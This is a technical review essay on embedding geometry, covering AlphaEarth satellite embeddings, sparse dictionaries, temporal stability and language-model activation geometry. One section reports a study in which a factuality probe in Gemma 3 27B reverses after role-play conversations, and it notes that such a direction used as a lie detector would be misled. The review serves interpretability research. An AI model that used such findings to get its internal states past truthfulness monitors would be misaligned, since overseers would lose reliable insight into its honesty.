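The sphere's curvature alone rotates the tangent spaces. Suppose the embeddings cover the part of the sphere that lies in an 11-dimensional subspace, so eleven fixed axes describe every point exactly. Each tangent space has ten dimensions, because the fixed length rules out one. The tangent spaces at two embeddings separated by an angle φ share nine directions, and the remaining principal angle is φ.

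Brown and colleagues trained the embeddings of randomly paired places to be at right angles to each other. If this fully succeeded, random pairs in this example would have a largest principal angle of about 90 degrees but a mean principal angle of only 9 degrees. Adjacent places should have more similar embeddings and therefore smaller principal angles. Unit length could explain some large values of the largest angle, but not a large mean angle.

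The other evidence for curvature is that the mean local dimension (10.4) is 0.78 times the global participation ratio (13.3). But flat data can give very different values for this quotient. It is 1.5 for the ellipsoid with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, and about 0.05 for the example with 200 atoms.

Flat data can also match the AlphaEarth values. Imagine two flat, round, ten-dimensional pieces with the same centre, five shared directions and half of the embeddings each. If the variance within each piece is 1 in every direction, the overall variance is 1 in the five shared directions and ½ in the ten others. The participation ratio is

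(5 × 1 + 10 × ½)² / (5 × 1² + 10 × (½)²) = 100/7.5 = 13.3.

The local dimension is 10 almost everywhere, so these two flat pieces reproduce both AlphaEarth numbers almost exactly. One dictionary of 15 atoms, with positive or negative coefficients, describes every point. The quotient therefore can't be used to distinguish a curved surface from several flat ones.

### Concept directions

The third premise matters most for interpretation because an analyst who reads rainfall from an embedding needs to know whether the same direction works everywhere. Rahman and colleagues found cosines between local and national directions ranging from 0.14 for precipitation to 0.36 for elevation. To judge these cosines, we need to know what values the method would produce if the direction never changed.

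The coefficients from ridge regression are

w = (C + (α/n)I)⁻¹ c,

where C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, c is their covariance with the concept, n is the number of points and α is the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. Both C and c depend on the neighbourhood, so w can change even if the network encodes the concept in the same way everywhere.

Suppose the neighbours vary mainly in ten directions and the penalty suppresses the other 54. As on the circle, the local fit recovers only the part of the concept's direction that lies within those ten. If the concept's direction is otherwise unrelated to them, the cosine between this part and the full direction is typically √(10/64), or about 0.40. A constant direction would therefore give about 0.40 instead of 1. Elevation is only slightly below 0.40, but precipitation and temperature are well below it, so their directions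 may really change, or the estimates may be noisy.

The fitted direction is probably noisy, because 100 points are too few to determine 64 coefficients well, especially in directions where the neighbours hardly vary. The penalty reduces this noise but also distorts the fitted direction.

The researchers set the penalty α to 1 but did not report whether they rescaled the coordinates first, which changes the penalty's effect. Without rescaling, the average variance per coordinate is at most 1/64, because the vectors have length 1. In a fit to 100 points, the penalty then shrinks the coefficient to 61% of its unpenalised value in a direction with that variance, and to about 14% in a direction with a tenth of it. The penalty has almost no effect on the national fit because that fit uses so many points, so the local and national directions would differ partly because of the penalty.

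Relationships between properties can also change with the size of the area. Wet places in the United States tend to be low-lying, but within a mountain range higher ground usually gets more rain. A formula for rainfall may therefore give elevation a negative weight nationally and a positive one locally, even if the embeddings encode elevation along a single fixed direction. This could help explain why precipitation had the least stable direction of the four properties.

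The national formulas are evidence for fixed directions, since they explained 84% of the variance in precipitation and 98% in elevation, but they may not work within a neighbourhood. An R² of 0.98 leaves a typical error of 14% of the national standard deviation. If this standard deviation is 700 metres, the error is about 100 metres, which is more than the difference between the highest and lowest ground in many neighbourhoods on the Great Plains. A more direct test would apply the national formula inside each neighbourhood and measure how much of the local variation it explains. Rahman and colleagues do not report this test.

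### Why the shifts may have failed

The failed attempts to change a property by moving an embedding are also weak evidence that directions rotate. Rahman and colleagues scaled each shift to the neighbours' standard deviation along the chosen direction, so a point hardly moves if its neighbours hardly vary in that direction.

Even along an ordinary direction, a shift may be too small to reach a different embedding. In a round, ten-dimensional neighbourhood of 100 points with radius r, one standard deviation is 0.29r, while the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.6r away. After a shift of one standard deviation, the original embedding is usually still the closest. Unless the researchers exclude it, the search for the nearest real embedding then returns it, and no property changes, whatever the shape of the space.

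This could explain why shifts along regression directions changed the target property by only 0.007 standard deviations. Shifts along local principal axes changed it by 0.073, possibly only because neighbours vary more along those axes, so a shift of the same number of standard deviations covers a greater distance.

Shifting an embedding moves it off the unit sphere, but this is probably not the cause, because rescaling it to length 1 would not change which real embedding is nearest.

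Young and Keshav provide better evidence about stable directions, although their fire tests used Tessera embeddings. They selected 32 atoms that became more active on land burned by the 2021 Dixie Fire in California. These atoms also responded most strongly in the first year after each of three other fires in the Sierra Nevada. When Young and Keshav removed the atoms' contribution from the Dixie embeddings, the accuracy of a linear fire detector fell by 19 percentage points, while removing the same number of random atoms had no measurable effect. Atoms selected on fires in the western United States also responded to fires in Europe, but not to logging or storm damage there. This suggests that some concepts can keep the same group of directions across continents, at least in Tessera.

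### What would follow if the premises were true

If better measurements confirmed all three premises, the axis claim would be false. The AlphaEarth results weaken this claim more than the others, even allowing for the problems with the baselines and angles. A larger fixed set of axes might still span most local variation, and the published angles do not show how many axes that would take.

The concept claim would fail for any property whose direction really rotates. The evidence against the claim is modest so far, because a fixed direction could produce much of the apparent rotation.

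The first two premises would not affect the coordinate claim. The third would count against it only if a concept depended on different coordinates in different regions for reasons other than the fitting method. Benson and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They sorted the classes on published maps into 20 groups, such as water and cropland, and tested how well each AlphaEarth coordinate separates the classes. The median coordinate was associated with 12 of the 20 groups. A short name for such a coordinate is likely to mislead, although a coordinate that tracked only temperature would also separate many kinds of land.

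None of the premises tests the claim about atoms, because tangent spaces also rotate under a sparse dictionary, as in the example with 200 atoms. Locally fitted concept directions can rotate too, because they depend on which atoms vary nearby. Rahman and colleagues are right that one set of principal axes describes local variation poorly, but their conclusion about dictionaries in general does not follow.

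### A global sparse dictionary for AlphaEarth

Benson and colleagues come closest to testing the atom claim. They took 210,000 random patches of land from around the world, each 640 metres across, and split them about evenly between training and testing. Their sparse autoencoders had 1,024 atoms, with an average of 16 active per pixel.

| Method, using 16 components or active atoms | AlphaEarth variance left unexplained |
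|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with learned atoms | 2.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder with fixed random atoms | 22% |
| First 16 principal components | 30% |

One list of atoms can therefore rebuild AlphaEarth embeddings from all over the world quite accurately. Varying the list's length from 512 to 2,048 atoms changed the explained share by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence for the atom claim as a statement about reconstruction.

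The 2.7% global error is weaker evidence about local variation, because most of the variance is between distant places. For a typical raw coordinate, only 9% of the variance is within a patch. If all of the error were within patches, the dictionary would miss about 30% of the variation between nearby pixels. This is a worst case, but the global figure alone cannot rule it out.

Individual atoms are also less global than the list that contains them. Benson and colleagues found that the leading atoms are in effect pieces of the leading principal components, each covering only one region of the world. The median distance over which an atom's activity stays correlated was 20 to 33 km, far shorter than for the raw coordinates. A single list with separate atoms for separate regions satisfies the atom claim, but it gives an analyst fewer concepts that apply across regions than "global" suggests.

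Good reconstruction does not give the atoms clear meanings either. In one of the trained autoencoders, 88% of the atoms in use were associated with at most one of the 20 groups, compared with 89% in the autoencoder with random atoms. Most of the trained atoms counted in that 88% were associated with no group. Benson and colleagues conclude that sparsity alone makes the atoms appear specific.

### How to test one list of atoms

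A direct test would ask whether a global dictionary describes the small differences between similar embeddings, including those from regions it was not trained on. It could work as follows:

1. Train one sparse autoencoder on embeddings from most of the world, leaving out whole regions such as the Mountain West. Fix the number of atoms and the number active at a time in advance.
2. In the regions left out, choose neighbourhoods by similarity of embeddings. Subtract the neighbourhood's mean from the embeddings and from their reconstructions, then measure how much of the remaining variation the dictionary explains.
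3. Repeat this with an equally large dictionary trained on other places in the same region, with random atoms, and with principal axes computed from the whole dataset.
4. At each point, take the space spanned by the active atoms and remove the direction of the embedding itself, since movement along it would leave the sphere. Compare the result with the tangent space from local PCA, using randomly split neighbourhoods to measure the sampling error.

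With 16 active atoms, the fourth step leaves at most 15 directions. Fifteen random directions would capture about 24% of the local variance, so the directions from the atoms need to capture much more than that.

If the atom claim is correct, the global dictionary should explain nearly as much local variation as the regional one. Places that share many active atoms should also share many tangent directions, even if they are thousands of kilometres apart.

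## Whether the geometry is stable across time

People usually apply a dictionary to embeddings other than the ones they built it from, so a dictionary is more useful if the geometry stays the same over time. "Time" has at least three meanings here:

- Calendar years: a frozen model, whose parameters no longer change, processes images from successive years. If the geometry is stable, a dictionary built from 2017 embeddings should also work for 2023.
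- Position in a text: a frozen language model reads further into a document or conversation. If the geometry is stable, a direction found with short prompts should keep its meaning later on.
- Training steps: the model's parameters change. If the geometry is stable, a dictionary made for one version of the model should survive further training.

A frozen model applies the same function to every input, so any change in the geometry across years or within a text comes from the inputs, whereas training changes the function itself.

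### Satellite embeddings from year to year

Rahman and colleagues describe AlphaEarth's geometry as temporally stable. The participation ratio of a single year's embeddings was 12.9, varying by ±0.12 over seven years, and the yearly eigenvalue spectra looked the same when plotted together. They also call the yearly estimates of local dimension stable, but give no numbers for them.

A spectrum shows how much variance lies along each axis, but not which direction each axis points. Suppose a flat cloud has variances of 4 and 1, and its long axis is horizontal one year and vertical the next. The participation ratio is 25/17 = 1.47 in both years, although the long axis has turned 90 degrees. Rahman and colleagues planned to compute principal angles between the main axes of different years, which would detect such a turn, but their results do not include these angles.

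Pooling the years indirectly tests whether the axes moved. Combining the two years of the flat cloud gives a variance of 2.5 along each axis, so the participation ratio rises to 2. Similarly, if AlphaEarth's axes had pointed in unrelated directions each year, pooling seven years would have raised the participation ratio from 12.9 to about 41. The pooled ratio is only 13.3, so the leading national axes must have stayed nearly the same. This is unsurprising, because the dataset contains the same places each year and most of them changed little.

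Local axes can change even when the national axes are stable. If the fence of separate posts described earlier is 100 metres long and every one-metre post falls flat across the row, the direction within each post turns by 90 degrees. The main axis of the whole fence does not move, because the posts' own extent accounts for only about 0.01% of the total variance. Detecting such a change requires local PCA for each year, which Rahman and colleagues do not report. *Forecasting Earth Surface Change in Embedding Space* (2026) describes the continuity of Earth embeddings over time as largely unexplored.

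Rahman and colleagues also cite the study that produced the dimension dictionary, which found that the relationships between coordinates and environmental variables had a mean correlation of 0.963 between years. The dictionary should therefore look much the same whichever year it comes from. This supports the coordinate claim over time, but only at the national scale. A coordinate could track rainfall across the country equally well every year without tracking it inside a single valley.

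### Movement without lasting change

Individual places move in the embedding space from year to year. *AlphaEarth distinguishes cities but compresses urban variation* (Renninger, 2026) tracks the average embeddings of 1,000 cities in 162 countries from 2017 to 2024. Each year's average came from a different sample of pixels, so it would shift even if nothing else changed. To estimate this effect, Renninger repeatedly split one year's pixels into random halves and compared the halves' averages. Cities moved nearly eight times as far between adjacent years as resampling would explain.

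The typical city's embedding moved about 11.5 degrees from one year to the next, but after seven years it was only 13.4 degrees from where it started. Seven yearly moves of this size in unrelated directions would have taken it about 30 degrees away. This is consistent with an embedding that stays roughly in place, with a separate disturbance each year.

Weather and real changes in the city could cause part of the disturbance, but the satellites also contribute. When the radar satellite Sentinel-1B failed, 159 of the cities lost one of their two viewing directions. The spread of embeddings within those cities shrank by 4.1 percentage points more than in the other 841 cities. Local geometry can therefore change even if the land and the model stay the same. Renninger concludes that the differences between AlphaEarth's annual layers are "not yet validated for comparison over time".

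National axes can be stable despite these movements because differences between places are usually much larger. Cities that share neither a continent nor a climate are about 76 degrees apart on average. But Leeds and Sheffield are only 3.4 degrees apart, so an analyst who compares one city's embedding from 2019 with another's from 2020 could mistake the effect of the year for a difference between the cities.

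*TESSERA v2* (2026) sets a sensible standard for annual embeddings. They should stay the same where the land cover does, respond clearly to real change, and return to their earlier values after a temporary event. The first version of Tessera's embeddings fell short of this standard over London, where the satellites' paths left visible stripes. The second version has no visible stripes in the same area.

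### What an annual embedding may leave out

Embeddings may also seem stable because they omit details that vary from year to year. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* tested this for farmland in Morocco. The researchers summarised 36 months of satellite measurements for each field with statistics such as the average, the range and the month of the highest value. They used ridge regression and random forests to try to predict each statistic from the field's 64 coordinates.

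| Summary of a satellite measurement | Median R² on held-out fields |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation | 0.73 |
| Range from lowest to highest | 0.63 |
| Month of the highest value | 0.20 |

For the greenness measure NDVI, R² was 0.90 for the average and 0.23 for the timing of the peak. The averages were also easy to predict with a linear model, since ridge regression did better than the random forest for 30 of the 32.

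This gap suggests that AlphaEarth records the typical state of a field much better than the timing of its seasons. But the test probably exaggerates the gap, because the measurements ran from January 2023 to December 2025, while an AlphaEarth embedding covers one calendar year. If the peak fell outside that year, the embedding could not reveal its exact month. A fairer test would use the timing of the peak within the embedding's year.

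Young and Keshav similarly found that small fires from which the land recovers quickly are detectable in Tessera's embeddings but not in AlphaEarth's, possibly because the two models handle time differently in training. An analyst comparing years may therefore prefer AlphaEarth for slow changes, but its stability is little help for detecting brief ones.

### Concept directions during a conversation

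Language models offer a more direct test of whether a concept direction keeps its meaning. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They took the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" and fitted a logistic regression, a linear formula that estimates whether the answer is true.

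The formula gives each question q and answer a a score φ(q, a). The researchers then measured

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)],

summed over the questions. A positive margin means that true answers lie further along the factuality direction than false ones. A negative margin means that the order has reversed.

A short exchange about "opposite day" reversed the direction that separated true answers from false ones. The user told the model to give the opposite of each real answer, and two examples followed. True answers to unrelated science questions then scored lower than false ones. A direction for ethics also reversed. The original true-false direction may have tracked which answer was expected rather than which was true, because the two coincide in ordinary prompts. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted it with opposite-day prompts in the training data, so that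 the new direction separated true from false answers in both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, a model made claims about chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. After each conversation, the margin for general facts was roughly the same as before, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

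| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The "correct" answers about consciousness are open to dispute, which is one reason to include the less ambiguous chakras conversation.

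Repeating the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies had a similar effect. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Clearly fictional stories changed the margin much less. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

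The results are strong evidence that this direction does not mean "true" in every context. They do not show that the direction rotated, because the researchers kept it fixed and measured how the answers moved along it. If the whole direction had reversed, general facts should have reversed too, but they did not. A better explanation is that the direction represents something like "what the current speaker would assert", which matches the truth for most questions but not for the topic of the role play. The Othello network likewise seems to have represented discs as "mine" rather than "black".

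Under this explanation, one dictionary could still describe the whole conversation if the atom were given a different name. But someone who uses the direction as a lie detector would be misled under either explanation. Lampinen and colleagues also found cases in which the same steering intervention had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They did not test whether the factuality direction itself causes the model's answers, and they used only a small number of conversations.

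Directions can also differ with depth in the network. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, fitted separate factuality directions for prompts asking a model to be honest and prompts asking it to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel in the layers where they first emerged and nearly opposite in later layers. Later layers may therefore represent the model's upcoming answer more than the fact behind it.

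### The number of active concepts along a text

Even if every atom keeps its meaning, the number of atoms needed may change as a text goes on. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that standard sparse autoencoders assume it does not. An SAE's training objective adds up a separate error and sparsity penalty for each token. Minimising this sum is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under a prior distribution of the form

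P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T)).

Because the prior is a product of identical factors, the codes are stationary under the prior. The code at each position is independent of the others and equally sparse on average.

The geometry of real activations changes over the course of a text. Lubana and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of activations at each position across many texts in two language models. The dimension rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data built to be stationary. This makes sense, since longer texts can differ in more ways.

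They also found that the activations of the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance of the current token's activation. Part of this is guaranteed, because 500 vectors can span 500 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would explain 25% of the variance in a 2,000-dimensional space. But 80% is far more, so neighbouring activations are clearly not independent.

These findings matter most for SAEs with a fixed cap on active atoms. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the cap is no higher than the dimension of the local tangent space, an accurate SAE must use different atoms for nearby points. This is because a fixed set of K atoms spans at most K dimensions, too few to follow a patch with more. An SAE with 16 active atoms might use the same set throughout a 12-dimensional patch early in a text, but it would have to switch sets within a 20-dimensional patch later on.

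An SAE that uses a penalty instead of a cap can activate more atoms when an input requires them, so the assumption is only a preference in that case. Neither kind of SAE necessarily needs a larger dictionary for later tokens. The rising dimension is therefore evidence against a fixed number of active atoms, but it doesn't show whether one dictionary is enough.

The alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose in fact keeps a single list. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new. Both parts use the same dictionary D:

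x ≈ D(z_predicted + z_new).

Only the new part has to be sparse. The predicted code is a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, so it can use many atoms and change slowly.

The method reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations on web text as accurately as the best standard SAE, with a normalised error of 0.139 for both. Its predicted codes matched the slowly changing part of the activations much more closely, with a similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the standard SAEs, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. In short stories, tokens from the same event had similar predicted codes. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predicted codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the SAE codes grouped them according to the misleading one.

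An SAE's codes can miss structure that lasts over many tokens even when the SAE reconstructs its input well. In these experiments, changing how the codes depend on context recovered much of that structure without a separate dictionary for each part of the text.

### Local dimension during training

Further training can change the geometry in one region and leave others almost unchanged. *Less is More* (2025) measured this in RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words. The researchers trained it further on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel. They estimated the local dimension around the same tokens before and after this training, applying TwoNN to each token's 128 nearest neighbours.

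The mean local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations on MultiWOZ booking conversations held out of the training, but changed by only 0.08 on Reddit comments and 0.10 on Wikipedia articles. A dictionary made before this training might therefore still suit Wikipedia but not MultiWOZ.

Local dimension also changed in stages as models learned. In a model trained to recognise emotions in conversations, the dimension dropped from 9.9 to 7.3 after one pass through the data, then rose to about 8. The rise coincided with overfitting, when the model's errors on new data grew.

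In a small network trained to add numbers modulo 197, by contrast, local dimension first rose, then fell just as the network began to solve sums outside its training data. When trained on only 10% or 15% of the possible sums, the network memorised them without learning the general rule, and its local dimension stayed mostly flat after the initial rise.

These results show that the number of local directions can change, but not whether the directions themselves rotate. Even on Reddit and Wikipedia, where the changes were small, the tangent spaces may have rotated. *Less is More* matched each token with its counterpart in the retrained model, so a similar study could compare the tangent spaces of each pair directly. Comparing learned dictionaries would be less informative, because even two SAEs trained on the same activations can have different atoms.

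AlphaEarth's published annual layers all come from one version of the model, so this problem does not affect comparisons between them. It would arise if Google released embeddings from a retrained version.

### How to test whether local directions are stable

A sound test has to distinguish real turning from the errors of local PCA. It could work as follows:

1. Choose fixed probe points. For satellite embeddings, these could be places with unchanged land cover and satellite coverage. For a conversation, they could be the same questions asked after each turn, and for training, the same tokens in each version of the model.
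2. Find 100 neighbours of each probe by similarity of embeddings in one period. Keep the same neighbours in every period, and divide them at random into two halves, A and B.
3. In each period, run local PCA separately on A and B, keeping the same number of directions each time.
4. Compute the principal angles between A in one period and B in another.
5. As the null comparison, compute the angles between A and B within a single period. Repeat the whole procedure with many random divisions.

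If the geometry is stable, the angles between periods should be about as large as those within a period. In the earlier example of a noisy ten-dimensional sheet, two halves of 50 points typically differed by 30 degrees. An angle of 31 degrees between years would be no evidence that the sheet had turned, while 45 degrees would be good evidence.

It is important to compare A with B, rather than A with itself, because the same neighbours produce similar sampling errors in both periods. If no embedding changed, the angle between A in one year and A in the other would be exactly zero. In this comparison, a real turn of 10 degrees would look small beside the null value of 30 degrees, and the researcher would miss it.

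A second control should replace the conversation with unrelated text of the same length, to separate the effect of the conversation's content from the effect of position. Each group of activations also needs to be centred on its own mean, because context can shift different concepts by different amounts.

Testing whether a concept direction is stable across time requires fitting a linear formula in one period and applying it unchanged in another. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026) uses a similar check for crop classifiers, training them on all years but one and testing them on the year left out. It also measures whether each crop's average embedding stays the same, but an unchanged average is not enough to show that the geometry is stable, because the directions of variation around it can still change.

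## Local geometry in language-model activations

Language models are a useful second case because researchers control their inputs. Researchers can put one word into many sentences and measure how its activation changes, or use the network's formulas to calculate which directions an activation can move in. Activations also have thousands of entries, compared with AlphaEarth's 64, which leaves more room for directions to differ between regions.

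### Token embeddings before any context

A language model first looks up each token's vector in a table, so a token starts with the same vector in every sentence. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether these vectors form a manifold in GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

The test counts the tokens within distance r of a chosen token. On a d-dimensional manifold, this count grows as rᵈ, so a plot of its logarithm against log r is a straight line with slope d. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser model, the fiber bundle, which allows extra directions at small scales. A thick cable, for example, looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from far away. Under this model, the slope can fall as r grows but cannot rise.

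All four models failed the manifold test at some tokens, at a significance level of 0.001, and all except Pythia also failed the fiber-bundle test. In GPT-2, the distribution of local dimensions had at least three peaks. Llemma and Mistral share a token list but have quite different patterns of failure, so Robinson and colleagues conclude that training strongly affects the geometry.

A set can fail both tests and still have a simple dictionary. One example is a floor with a thin flagpole standing on it. Around a point one metre up the pole, the number of points within distance r grows in proportion to r until r reaches one metre, and then much faster as the floor is included. This rise in slope rules out both models, yet three fixed atoms describe every point, two for the floor and one for the pole. The failures are therefore good evidence that the number of local directions varies, which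 would also happen with a sparse dictionary if some tokens use more atoms than others.

The slopes are hard to measure. Around the token "#" in GPT-2 the slope is about 53, so increasing the radius by only 5% includes 13 times as many tokens. Each estimate therefore comes from a narrow band of distances, in which a change in density can look like a change in dimension. These vectors are only the model's input, and activations in later layers depend on context.

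### How context moves a concept

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured what context does to a word's activation. Their neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. Five other prompts directed attention to its category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general world knowledge. For a word w and a prompt τ, the displacement is

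φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, neutral),

where r is the activation at the word. The main experiment used about 1,000 words. In all, the study covers 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Hu and colleagues found that a prompt moves different words differently. They rescaled these displacements to length 1 and ran PCA on them. In the four models for which they give a detailed breakdown, the leading component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance. They conclude that no shared steering direction describes the effect of context.

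That conclusion is too strong. PCA subtracts the average displacement before it looks for components, so the 7–15% describes only the variation around that average, which is the vector normally used to steer a model. In the same study, the mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, which corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees apart. At these angles, the average direction accounts for roughly 40–60% of the prompt's effect, measured by the displacement's squared length.

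The other half varies from word to word, partly in a systematic way. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, with rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32. Concrete words stayed closer to the shared direction than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest, and the strongest accounts for about 17% of the variance in ranks.

Other models share these differences, which is the best evidence that they are not noise. Hu and colleagues predicted how a held-out word would move in Llama 3.1 8B by averaging the displacements of other words in that model, weighting each word by how similarly it and the held-out word moved in Qwen 2.5 7B. After they subtracted the average displacement, the predictions still pointed partly in the right direction, while predictions with shuffled weights did not. The method also worked for Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

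More capable models also moved words in more similar ways. The researchers compared each model's displacements with those of Qwen 2.5 32B, which had the highest score in the study on MMLU, a general knowledge test. This similarity correlated at 0.78 with a model's MMLU score but only 0.31 with its size. Hu and colleagues say they can't rule out that capability is confounded with the quality of the training data.

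A single dictionary shared by all words could produce these results. Suppose the sensory prompt adds two atoms to every word: a general one for "sensory" and one of ten equally common ones, such as "sour" or "loud". These eleven atoms describe every displacement exactly. If they are all perpendicular and equally strong, the leading component explains 1/9, or 11%, of the variance around the average, and the mean squared angle is 0.54. Both values fall within the reported ranges. The results are evidence against reducing a change of context to one vector, but they fit a list of atoms well.

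The prompts also differ in length and wording, so part of each displacement may have little to do with the concept. Hu and colleagues used only English, and short artificial prompts may move words differently from ordinary text.

### An atlas of charts

An atlas covers the globe with flat maps, each with its own coordinates, and a traveller can convert between two maps wherever they overlap. Javidnia proposes describing activations in the same way instead of with one dictionary. The main experiment used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, whose activations have 3,072 entries:

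1. Collect about 200,000 activations from layer 16 while the model reads encyclopedia articles, web pages and code.
2. Sort them into 128 clusters. Each cluster is a chart, and PCA on its members gives the chart 32 axes.
3. For two neighbouring charts, collect the activations near their border, meaning those for which these charts have the two closest centres.
4. Fit a linear formula that converts the border activations' coordinates in the first chart into their coordinates in the second. The rotation closest to this formula, Q, is the transport between the charts.
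5. Compute another rotation, P, that aligns the two sets of axes as well as possible without using the border activations.

Shearing is the disagreement between the two rotations,

‖Q − P‖ / (2√k),

where k is the number of axes, here 32, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If Q and P differ by an angle θ in every direction, shearing is sin(θ/2). The mean over 173 links between charts was 0.20, which corresponds to 23 degrees. Two unrelated rotations would give about 0.71.

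Holonomy is the net rotation of an arrow carried around a loop of charts. For example, suppose there are three flat charts, A, B and C. Carrying an arrow from A to B rotates it by 30 degrees relative to the local axes, and carrying it from B to C rotates it by another 20. If the step from C back to A rotates it by −50 degrees, the arrow returns unchanged, and one could redraw the axes of B and C so that it has the same coordinates in all three charts.

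But if the last step turns it by only −10 degrees, the arrow returns 40 degrees away from where it started. Redrawing the axes can shift this turn from one link to another but can't remove it, so no choice of axes gives the arrow the same coordinates everywhere. Javidnia measures the defect of a loop as

‖h − I‖ / √(2k),

where h is the total rotation round the loop and I is the identity, which leaves everything unchanged. For a turn of θ in every direction, this equals √(1 − cos θ), so the 40-degree example scores 0.48.

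In Llama, the mean defect over 84 loops was 0.55, equivalent to a turn of about 46 degrees. Part of this comes from ill-conditioned links, where the fitted formula almost flattens some direction and a small error in the data can change the rotation a lot. Removing the worst links lowered the mean to 0.46, or 38 degrees, but left only 17 loops, so the second average is less representative.

The scores are reproducible, but that alone does not establish that they measure a failure of global dictionaries. The mean holonomy defect stayed between 0.54 and 0.58 with 64, 128 or 256 charts. It was 0.55 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.69 in Qwen 2.5 3B. Across Llama's layers, it ranged from 0.43 at layer 12 to 0.67 at layer 4.

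### What the atlas scores mean

Javidnia gives a range of 0 to 1 for both scores. This is correct for shearing, but the holonomy defect can reach √2, when the loop reverses every direction. A random rotation scores about 1, because

‖h − I‖² = 2k − 2 tr(h),

and the trace of a random rotation, tr(h), is zero on average.

In a control experiment in the paper's appendix, Javidnia replaced each chart's PCA axes with 32 random directions and repeated the analysis. The mean holonomy defect rose to 1.002, matching that of random rotations, and the median shearing rose from 0.21 to 0.64. The real charts fit together far better than the random ones, so the scores depend on structure in the activations.

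However, judging a global dictionary requires a comparison with data built from one sparse list of atoms, rather than with random axes. Under the same procedure, such data would not score zero either. Q and P are certain to agree only if the border activations lie entirely within the first chart's axes. A chart keeps only 32 of 3,072 dimensions, and if the part it omits is correlated with the part it keeps, the fitted formula picks up this correlation and Q differs from P.

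Three perpendicular atoms are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first chart's axes are atoms 1 and 2, and the second chart's are atom 1 and the diagonal halfway between atoms 2 and 3. Aligning the axes directly requires no turn, so P is the identity. Now suppose atoms 1 and 3 are always equally active near the border. The formula then predicts the diagonal coordinate partly from atom 1, and the nearest rotation is 22.5 degrees. Shearing is 0.195, almost the same as the mean in Llama, although all the data come from one list of three atoms. This example is artificial, but real features also tend to occur together.

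Another problem is that reversing the sign of a PCA axis can change the holonomy scores, even though that sign is arbitrary. For each link, Javidnia computes the mismatch PᵀQ, which goes from the first chart to the second and back, so it is a rotation within the first chart. The procedure multiplies these mismatches around the loop even though they belong to different charts, which treats the first axis of one chart as if it were the first axis of the next.

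If this makes the mismatches effectively unrelated, they should build up along a loop at a predictable rate. A shearing of 0.20 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.92 per link, so the expected cosine is 0.71 after four links and 0.66 after five. The reported average holonomy defect of 0.55 corresponds to a cosine of 0.69. Shearing alone would produce that average in loops of four or five links, so holonomy adds little independent evidence.

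Some values for individual links also conflict with the paper's summary. One link has a shearing of about 0.70 in a stability test, but the reported maximum over all links is 0.37. Another has a value of 0.04, below the reported minimum of 0.06 for its set. No single rescaling would fix both. The averages are safer to use because they recur across several of the paper's experiments.

The atlas results are reasonable evidence that small sets of PCA axes from neighbouring regions do not fit together neatly, which counts against the axis claim. However, the measurements are not enough to justify Javidnia's rejection of a single feature dictionary.

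### Following a direction from chart to chart

*Semantic Sections*, Javidnia's follow-up paper, searches the same three models for concepts that consist of a family of local directions.

The search starts from one axis of one chart and uses the transports to carry it to neighbouring charts, up to eight steps away. Where several routes reach the same chart, it averages the arriving directions. It then discards charts where the directions disagree too much and classifies what is left:

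- A globalizable section covers at least six charts and at least one loop, and its direction returns from the loops nearly unchanged.
- A twisted section fits together across each link but returns from its loops noticeably turned.
- A tree-local section contains no loops, so nothing can contradict it.
- A fragile section fits none of these descriptions, usually because it covers too few charts.

From 512 starting axes per model, and after merging near-duplicates, the search found:

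| Model | Globalizable | Twisted | Tree-local | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 4 | 8 | 40 |

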